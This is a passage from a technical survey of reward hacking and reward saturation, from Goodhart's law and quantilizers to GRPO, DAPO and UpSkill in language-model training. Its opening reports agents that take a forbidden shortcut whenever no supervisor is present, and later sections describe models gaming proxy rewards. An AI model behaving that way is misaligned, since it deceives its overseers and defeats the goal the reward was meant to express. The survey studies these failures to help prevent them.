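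The figures suggest that the models failed in two ways. An agent that takes the shortcut in every unsupervised episode will have a hidden score 15 below its reward (half of 30). The model with 14 billion parameters fits this pattern, with a reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Its reward was also close to the estimated maximum, so it had learned to do what was rewarded. Two of the three runs with the 7-billion model had a reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. The gap is again 15, but the reward is another 15 lower, as it would be if the model also took the shortcut under supervision and was penalized for it. That model failed to explore, since it could have earned more by going round the square when the supervisor was there.

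### Hackability and simplification

Skalse and colleagues provide the terms for these differences. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, an agent can raise the proxy by switching to a policy that is truly worse. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. A simplification is a stricter kind of unhackable proxy, which may only merge policies that the true reward ranks. Three ways of spending 50 steps in Boat Race show how little protection this gives:

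| Policy | Proxy reward | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Anticlockwise laps | −50 | −50 |
| Back and forth on one arrow | 25 | 0 |
| Clockwise laps | 25 | 50 |

The proxy is unhackable on this set because switching to a policy with a higher proxy score never lowers the true score. It is also a simplification, because its only change to the true ranking is to score the last two policies equally. But an agent at the proxy's maximum may still have a true score of zero when 50 was available. Unhackability also doesn't prevent an agent from switching from laps to going back and forth, since the proxy score stays the same. A reward that is the same for every policy is unhackable too, whatever the true reward is, but an agent can't learn anything from it.

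A proxy can also be both hackable and saturated. In the cleaning example from the same paper, a proxy that rewards only a clean attic gives a higher score to a robot that cleans the attic than to one that cleans the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have the two rooms cleaned. This proxy also reaches its maximum once the attic is clean.

The result for Boat Race depends on comparing only three policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, there is an unhackable proxy that ranks at least some of the policies but does not rank them all exactly as the true reward does. For the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, an unhackable proxy either ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same return. The same result holds when comparing only policies that come close to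 the proxy's maximum.

To see why, suppose we add to the table an agent that races clockwise but sometimes bumps into the wall, losing two steps per episode. It enters 24 arrows instead of 25, which gives it a proxy reward of 22 and a true score of 48. The agent that goes back and forth perfectly has a proxy reward of 25 and a true score of zero, so the proxy ranks the worse agent higher. When two behaviors earn the same proxy reward if done perfectly, the proxy will favor the wrong one if the right one is harder to carry out, as laps probably are for an agent that is still learning.

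Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. Two rewards count as hackable even if no learning algorithm would ever make the bad switch, so hackability does not mean that hacking will happen.

### Goodhart's law and early stopping

Goodhart's law describes what happens as an agent gets better at a proxy, whereas hackability concerns which policies exist. The law is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) look for cases where the true reward first rises along with the proxy, then falls while the proxy keeps rising. They generated random environments, including grids, trees and cliffs, drew pairs of random rewards, and blended each pair to get proxies at different distances from the true reward. The true reward followed this pattern in 19.3%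 of 30,400 cases.

The paper's explanation is geometric. A policy can be described by a list η of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Its return is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the matching reward. The lists that some policy can produce form a solid with flat faces. Training moves through this solid in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too, until the path hits a face. The path must then turn to follow the face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

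Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to decide when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. Training should end as soon as

(gain in proxy return) / (change in η) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's reward vector)

where the lengths ignore any part of a reward that no policy can affect. Below this level, some true reward within the angle θ would fall if training went on. In their experiments the rule prevented the fall in every case. It was also expensive, since stopping early cost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

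The rule helps little on a plateau. Suppose the cleaning robot starts by cleaning each room with a probability of 50%, and the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen. The angle between this proxy and the owner's reward is about 35 degrees, and the rule stops training when the proxy's gain falls below 0.82 per unit of change in the three probabilities. The gain is 1.41 at first, so training continues until the robot always cleans the attic and the bedroom. After that, no change can raise the proxy, so the gain is zero and the rule stops training. The robot still cleans the kitchen only half the time.

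Early stopping can still keep an agent from losing performance it has already gained. It would have helped on the hurdle course, where the controller did worse after its DIAYN skills trained for longer. But if the proxy's only flaw is that it gives good and better policies the same score, stopping before the maximum can only leave the agent worse on both the proxy and the intended goal. Stopping at the maximum doesn't bring it any closer to the goal.

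Karwowski and colleagues also derive a training method that maximises the return under the worst true reward within the angle θ. This method would not get the kitchen cleaned either, because a true reward that penalises cleaning it is exactly as far from the proxy as one that favours cleaning it. The most cautious choice is therefore to stay at 50%, and going further requires more information about the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues suggest refining the proxy during training, at the points where its ambiguity begins to matter, and a plateau is such a point. Leike and colleagues mention a related method in which the agent asks a person when the designer's intention is unclear.

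### Deliberate maxima

Some designers deliberately cap the reward an agent can earn. An agent that can always earn more has a reason to try increasingly extreme behaviour, where a proxy is most likely to be wrong. A cap removes that reason once the agent reaches it. This resembles satisficing, a term from economics for accepting any option that is good enough instead of searching for the best.

Suppose a CoastRunners boat that races properly collects 1,000 points from the green blocks, while one that circles collects 3,000. If the designer caps the points from blocks at 1,000, the two behaviours earn the same reward, so a small bonus for finishing is enough to favour racing. Without the cap, the bonus would have to be worth more than 2,000 points.

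However, an agent may keep acting even if its reward has a maximum. Suppose a robot that plans ahead earns 1 if the red brick is on the blue one at the end of the day, and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is the probability that it has succeeded. After stacking the bricks, it might be 99% sure. Checking with a second camera could raise this to 99.9%, and guarding the table against passers-by could raise it a little more. The probability never quite reaches 1, so the expected reward never fully saturates. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom makes this argument about a machine whose goal is to make a fixed number of paperclips, which can always use more resources to check its count.

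The designer could tell the robot to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. The robot would then not need further checks, but it could still make them, since a plan to fill the room with cameras also passes the test. A time penalty is more selective. In the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues, reaching a goal earns a reward of 50 and each step subtracts 1, so another step of checking is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than two percentage points.

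A per-step penalty can itself encourage the wrong behavior. In Island Navigation, another of the gridworlds, stepping into the water ends the episode. Most of the models that Çağatan and Zhao trained learned to head for the water. They seemed to mistake it for the goal, and training reinforced the mistake because an agent that drowns quickly receives fewer penalties than one that wanders without finding the goal.

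A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits the search. It starts from a base distribution, such as the plans a person might come up with, ranks these plans by the proxy, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. No plan is more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If one plan in 10,000 exploits an error in the proxy and q is 1%, the quantilizer picks such a plan at most 1% of the time, while a maximiser would pick it every time. Leike and colleagues cite a similar result, that combining a good-enough level of reward with random choice greatly reduces the damage when the reward is wrong in only a few states.

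A quantilizer can also break the ties that saturation leaves, because it picks among equally good plans in proportion to their probability in the base distribution. In Boat Race, a base distribution of human drivers would consist mostly of laps, so the quantilizer would mostly complete laps. A base distribution of random moves would work much worse. The 33 million perfect routes would all be equally likely, with an average true score of 25, but together they make up only about one in 10²² of all random routes. To pick only from them, the quantilizer would need a q that small, which would make the 1/q limit too loose to protect against anything.

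## Language-model training when every answer earns full reward

A language model trained on problems with checkable answers can eventually earn full reward for every answer it gives to a problem. The model then learns nothing more from that problem under GRPO, a widely used training algorithm.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the language model is the policy, and each token (a word or part of a word) it writes is an action. A program checks the finished answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution or running the model's code on tests. A right answer usually earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, regardless of how the model reached it.

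### How GRPO compares answers

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where it raised a model's scores on four mathematics benchmarks by four to six points. It samples a group of answers to the same problem and uses their average reward as the baseline, so it does not need a second network to predict rewards. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

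If seven of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.378 and the wrong one has −2.646, so training makes the right answers more probable and the wrong one less probable. If all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that the update is the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplied by a direction from the wrong answers towards the right ones. For k right answers in a group of G, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. In a group of eight, it is 0.5 when four answers are right, 0.331 when seven are, and zero when all eight are.

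If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, all G answers are right with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight:

| Chance that an answer is right | All eight right | All eight wrong | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | under 0.1% | 92% | 8% |
| 5% | under 0.1% | 66% | 34% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99% |
| 95% | 66% | under 0.1% | 34% |
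| 99% | 92% | under 0.1% | 8% |

These figures apply to a single problem. If a model averages 95% accuracy across many problems, at least 66% of its groups will be all correct, and more if its accuracy varies between problems. If it always solved 95% of the problems and never solved the rest, every group would be either all correct or all wrong. Larger groups are more likely to include a mistake, but at 99% accuracy even a group of 64 is all correct 53% of the time.

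### Solved problems and unsolved ones

When every answer in a group is wrong, the gradient is also zero, but this is a sparse-reward failure, not saturation. The remedy is to help the model find a right answer. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the model guidance on problems where all its unaided answers failed, and *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) trains it on correct solutions from a teacher model.

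Researchers often count the two kinds of uniform group together. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports collapse rates of 28% to 45% across its models. Across 245 training runs, the share of uniform groups early in training explained 62% of the variance in final accuracy. But the runs differed in model size and problem difficulty. A weak model on hard problems will produce many all-wrong groups and finish with a low score, so the correlation does not prove that uniform groups caused the low scores.

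*What Broke & Why* (2026) also recommends tracking this share, and describes mathematics runs whose plateau looked like success but was caused by starvation. It classifies a run as saturated if the average reward is high and the groups still vary. This rule would miss a model that solves every problem, because its groups no longer vary. Counting all-right and all-wrong groups separately distinguishes success from starvation.

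Groups in which every answer is right become more common as a model improves. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the share of these groups kept growing during training. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that operate phone apps. After training, rewards varied least in groups whose average reward was close to 1.

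### What the full reward leaves out

If the designer only wants correct answers to these particular problems, a model that always answers them correctly has met the goal. The third condition for saturation holds only if some equally rewarded behaviour is better than the rest, for instance because its reasoning is sounder, it recovers better from mistakes or it includes more than one method.

The best evidence concerns recovery from mistakes. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had a model with 1.5 billion parameters answer each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems 128 times. It solved 2,455 of them every time and another 2,147 at least 121 times. For each problem in the second set, they took one of the rare wrong answers, cut it short at various points and let the model continue from there. The success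 rate tended to fall as the wrong beginning got longer, and some cut-off points brought it close to 50%. This weakness hardly affects the usual reward, because the model seldom makes such a bad start on its own.

There is less evidence about whether the reasoning is sound. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a reward for reasoning quality, judged by another language model, on problems that the trained model already solved. Average scores rose by about one point for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and fell by half a point for one with 4 billion. Checking only the final answer would miss faulty arguments that reach the right answer, but these experiments do not establish how common such arguments are.

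When no answer key is available, some methods reward whichever answer is most common in the group, so a wrong answer can earn the full reward. *TRUER* (2026) gives an example in which 18 of 32 responses share one wrong answer and 10 give the right one. The 18 earn 1 and the other 14 earn 0, so training makes the wrong answer more probable. If all 32 responses gave that answer, each would earn the maximum and GRPO would have no gradient to correct it.

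### Leaving out uniform groups

DAPO's remedy, dynamic sampling, discards every group of answers that are all correct or all wrong and keeps drawing new problems until the batch is full. Otherwise, the updates would shrink and become less stable as the model solved more problems. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, adding dynamic sampling raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 42 to 50. Plain GRPO had scored 30, and dynamic sampling was the last of several changes added to it, so its effect without the others could be different.

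Dynamic sampling requires more samples as the model improves. With groups of eight answers, the program has to sample about three groups to find one with both right and wrong answers when the model is 95% accurate, and about 13 when it is 99% accurate. DAPO's developers still reached the same performance sooner with dynamic sampling than without it. They point out that a few very long answers usually take up most of the generation time, so extra samples need not slow training much.

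*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling hindered further improvement once accuracy had peaked, at around step 75. The paper suggests that the filter can remove a problem's correct answers and leave only worse ones. That does not match DAPO's rule, which keeps or discards all of a problem's sampled answers together, so the cause remains unclear.

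When a group is discarded, the model also learns nothing about that problem. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that DAPO narrows training to problems of medium difficulty. It instead samples more answers to harder problems, so that each group is more likely to contain a right answer. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling but gives more weight to rare right answers on hard problems. Both methods mainly address starvation.

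A filter also needs a supply of unsolved problems. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a model trained with GRPO learned nothing from 30 safety prompts, each revisited about 80 times, but did learn from 1,000. Saturation is a plausible explanation, although the paper does not report how many groups had zero advantage.

### Learning from solved problems

Yang and colleagues trained models only on problems for which all eight sampled answers had been right. They then tried different ways of restoring a gradient. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and instruction following:

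| Training on solved problems | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| GRPO with two deliberately wrong solutions per group | 31.5 | 41.2 |
| GRPO with only the final answer changed | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| GRPO with a reward for varied approaches | 28.0 | 35.1 |
| GRPO with three imaginary rewards of zero | 30.7 | 35.9 |

Plain GRPO still improved the models, especially the larger one. A model can answer a problem correctly eight times and still sometimes get it wrong, so some groups will have contained mistakes during training.

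The most successful change was to ask the model for two wrong solutions and add them to the group. These solutions helped only if their reasoning was wrong too. When Yang and colleagues kept correct reasoning and changed only the final answer, training penalised the correct reasoning and scores fell below those of plain GRPO. The gains were uneven, with the larger model's score on AIME 2025 falling from 27.4 to 25.5 and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters improving by only 0.7 points on average.

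Adding imaginary rewards of zero to those of eight correct answers lowers the group's mean, so every answer gets a positive advantage. The advantage is the same for each, so it does not favour one solution over another. If nearly all of the model's answers are correct, making them all more probable has almost no effect on average, and individual updates mostly add noise.

He and colleagues use a similar technique and report gains of four to six percentage points over GRPO for models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. However, they trained on 500 problems of intermediate difficulty and also added imaginary positive rewards to all-wrong groups. In those groups, the technique makes the sampled wrong answers less probable, which may explain why it worked better than in the tests on solved problems.

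The reward for varied approaches has a similar weakness. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) shows mathematically that such a reward restores differences within a uniform group. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the reward restored these differences, but the average score fell below that of plain GRPO for both models.

Kim and colleagues instead changed where the model starts. They trained it to continue from the beginnings of its own wrong answers, choosing beginnings from which it succeeded about half the time. The group is then usually mixed, and the model gets practice at correcting a mistake. They compared this with new problems from a harder collection, which the model also solved about half the time. The scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, and the last column gives the fall in accuracy when the model has to continue from the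 first 30% of one of its own wrong answers:

| Training data | Average score | Fall after a wrong beginning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 12.0 points |
| Solved problems | 40.7% | 13.1 points |
| New problems of medium difficulty | 44.0% | 16.9 points |
| Solved problems with wrong beginnings | 44.5% | 6.5 points |

The model could therefore still learn about as much from solved problems as from new ones, as long as training reached the situations in which it failed. Training on new problems restored the gradient and raised the score, but did not make the model better at recovering from a bad start. The recovery test used 131 problems that every model sometimes got wrong, so it does not measure recovery on solved problems alone.

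The method made the model less inclined to follow reasoning that was already right. When given a correct beginning, the trained model's accuracy rose by 12.1 points, compared with 20.0 for the untrained model. Progress stopped after 600 steps, when the average score was 44.5%. Collecting new mistakes from the improved model and training for another 600 steps raised the score to 45.0%. Kim and colleagues tested one small model, and only on mathematics.

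### Pass@k and the value of variety

If a user can check answers automatically, it may be enough for one of several attempts to be right. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is right. For k independent attempts with success rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose one model always solves 60% of a set of problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 60% chance of solving each problem. Their average reward is the same, but pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts is correct, is 60% for the first model and 99% for the second. Ordinary training does not distinguish between them, and it can turn the second into the first by making each answer more predictable.

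Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, adapted mutual information skill learning to this problem. Eysenbach and Zheng are among the co-authors. UpSkill puts a label such as "Strategy 3" before the question, where the number is the skill code z. During training it draws z at random from five codes. Besides the reward for a right answer, the model receives

the sum over tokens of log [ p(token | question, z) / average of p(token | question, z′) over all five codes ]

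where each probability also depends on the tokens before it. The reward is high when an answer is probable under its own code and improbable under the others. At test time the model answers once with each code.

Shah and colleagues prove a link with pass@k under two assumptions, one of which is that the five skills together give the same mixture of answers as the original model. The overall success rate then stays fixed, and pass@k rises if the skills differ in their chances of success. If each of the five skills succeeds half the time, all five fail 3.1% of the time. If their success rates are instead 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the average is still 50%, but all five fail only 0.9% of the time.

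The other assumption is that a skill whose answers differ from the original model's also has a different success rate. A number η sets the smallest difference in success rate for a given difference between the distributions of answers. The proof then guarantees that pass@k closes at least the following fraction of its gap to 100%:

1 − exp(−k η² I² / 2φ²), with φ = k log k / (k − 1)

Here I is the mutual information between the code and the answer. For five perfectly distinguishable skills, I is log 5 and the exponent is −1.6η². The guarantee is only 1.6% of the gap when η is 0.1, and there is no guarantee when η is zero.

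### UpSkill's results

In the first test, a tiny model received three digits. It had to choose one as a target and produce it from the other two using addition, subtraction, multiplication, division or remainder. After ordinary GRPO, pass@1 and pass@5 were both 79.3%, so four extra attempts added nothing. With UpSkill, different codes favoured different operations, and pass@5 rose to 89.7%, but pass@1 fell to 39.0%.

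When Shah and colleagues penalised the model for moving away from its starting distribution, without any reward for distinguishable skills, pass@1 reached 90.8% and pass@5 reached 94.0%. Adding the UpSkill reward to the penalty lowered pass@5 for this model.

The main test used GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic word problems, with 2,000 problems for training and 500 for testing. The table shows the run with the highest pass@5 for each model and type of training:

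| Model | Training | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | None | 53.4% | 86.0% |
| | GRPO | 58.5% | 89.8% |
| | UpSkill | 64.7% | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | None | 77.0% | 90.4% |
| | GRPO | 84.2% | 93.2% |
| | UpSkill | 78.0% | 94.0% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen, 1.5 billion | None | 31.2% | 70.4% |
| | GRPO | 36.2% | 75.6% |
| | UpSkill | 20.4% | 60.6% |

Qwen improved on both pass@1 and pass@5, so some of its pass@5 gain may come from better single answers rather than variety. For Llama, UpSkill's advantage in pass@5 was four of the 500 problems, and its pass@1 was 6.2 points below the best GRPO run. The R1 model got worse on both measures.

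The table also leaves out runs in which performance collapsed or the relevant rewards did not rise. Shah and colleagues reported only five of their 12 UpSkill runs and five of their nine GRPO runs. UpSkill did not generally improve scores on HumanEval, a programming benchmark not used in training, and Llama scored below its original level.

Training Qwen on the mutual information reward alone raised pass@1 from 53.4% to 61.6% and pass@5 from 86.0% to 91.2%. The reward contains no information about which answers are right, so these increases need another explanation, which could be as simple as a clearer answer format.

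### Superficial differences between answers

UpSkill's reward can favour skills that differ in ways that do not matter. If each of the five codes makes the model begin with a different word and then write the same solution, the first token alone identifies the code and earns log 5, or 1.609 nats. The mutual information is then at its maximum, as in DIAYN, but all five attempts succeed or fail together. This case corresponds to η = 0 in the proof.

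Trained models moved some way in this direction. Shah and colleagues observed that differences between tokens tended to reflect formatting or paraphrasing rather than different strategies. One Qwen model used Spanish for one code, Chinese for another and programming syntax for a third. In two full answers they published, both skills solve a laundry problem with the same two divisions and one subtraction, and differ mainly in that one lists the given facts and uses letters for the unknown amounts.

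Such differences can still be useful if they lead to different mistakes, and pass@5 did rise for two of the three models. But the reward does not require the differences to be useful. In some failed runs, the model earned the reward by producing a different kind of gibberish for each code, and it gave far fewer right answers.

The training log is consistent with a saturated reward but does not prove it. One Qwen run, with a weight of 5 on the mutual information reward, ended with an average of 8.05, which is five times log 5. If this figure includes the weight, the skills were perfectly distinguishable. But the training log shows identical results for a run with a weight of 1, which suggests a copying error. UpSkill's formula also averages over all codes equally at every token, even when earlier tokens have already revealed the code, so its total can exceed log 5.

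Increasing the number of codes to 10 or 20 did not improve pass@k. Shah and colleagues suggest that many of these problems can be solved in only one or two broad ways. They also tried measuring mutual information from numerical summaries of each answer's meaning, which should make changes in wording count for less. The estimate was too noisy, and training often became unstable.

### Rewarding pass@k directly

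A training objective can also reward a group of answers for their collective success. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) argues that if users sample several answers to find one that works, training should maximise pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) extends the idea to graded scores by rewarding the best of K answers.

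The simplest version gives every answer in the group a reward of 1 if any of them is right. If only one of five answers is right, the four wrong ones earn the same reward, so training reinforces them too. *RSPO* (2025) calls this "hitchhiking". Better estimators credit each answer for what it adds to the group. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes one whose average advantage is zero, to make training more stable.

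A pass@k objective also changes how much each problem contributes to training. Its gradient is the ordinary gradient of p, the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt, multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 5, that factor is 3.28 when p is 10%, 0.31 at 50% and 0.00003 at 95%. Pass@5 is already 97% when p is 50%, so the objective nears its maximum much earlier than the ordinary reward does and provides even less training signal on problems the model usually solves.

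*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that pass@k training can lower overall pass@1, the success rate on single attempts, because the extra weight on hard problems can pull the model's shared parameters in a direction that hurts it. But Shah and colleagues cite work in which pass@k training improved both pass@1 and pass@k.

Unlike UpSkill's reward, a pass@k objective gives no credit for five different openings to the same wrong solution. But it requires a way to check answers, and it gives no credit for a second method once the first always works. Shah and colleagues expect the two approaches to complement each other, but they compared UpSkill only with untrained models and ordinary GRPO.
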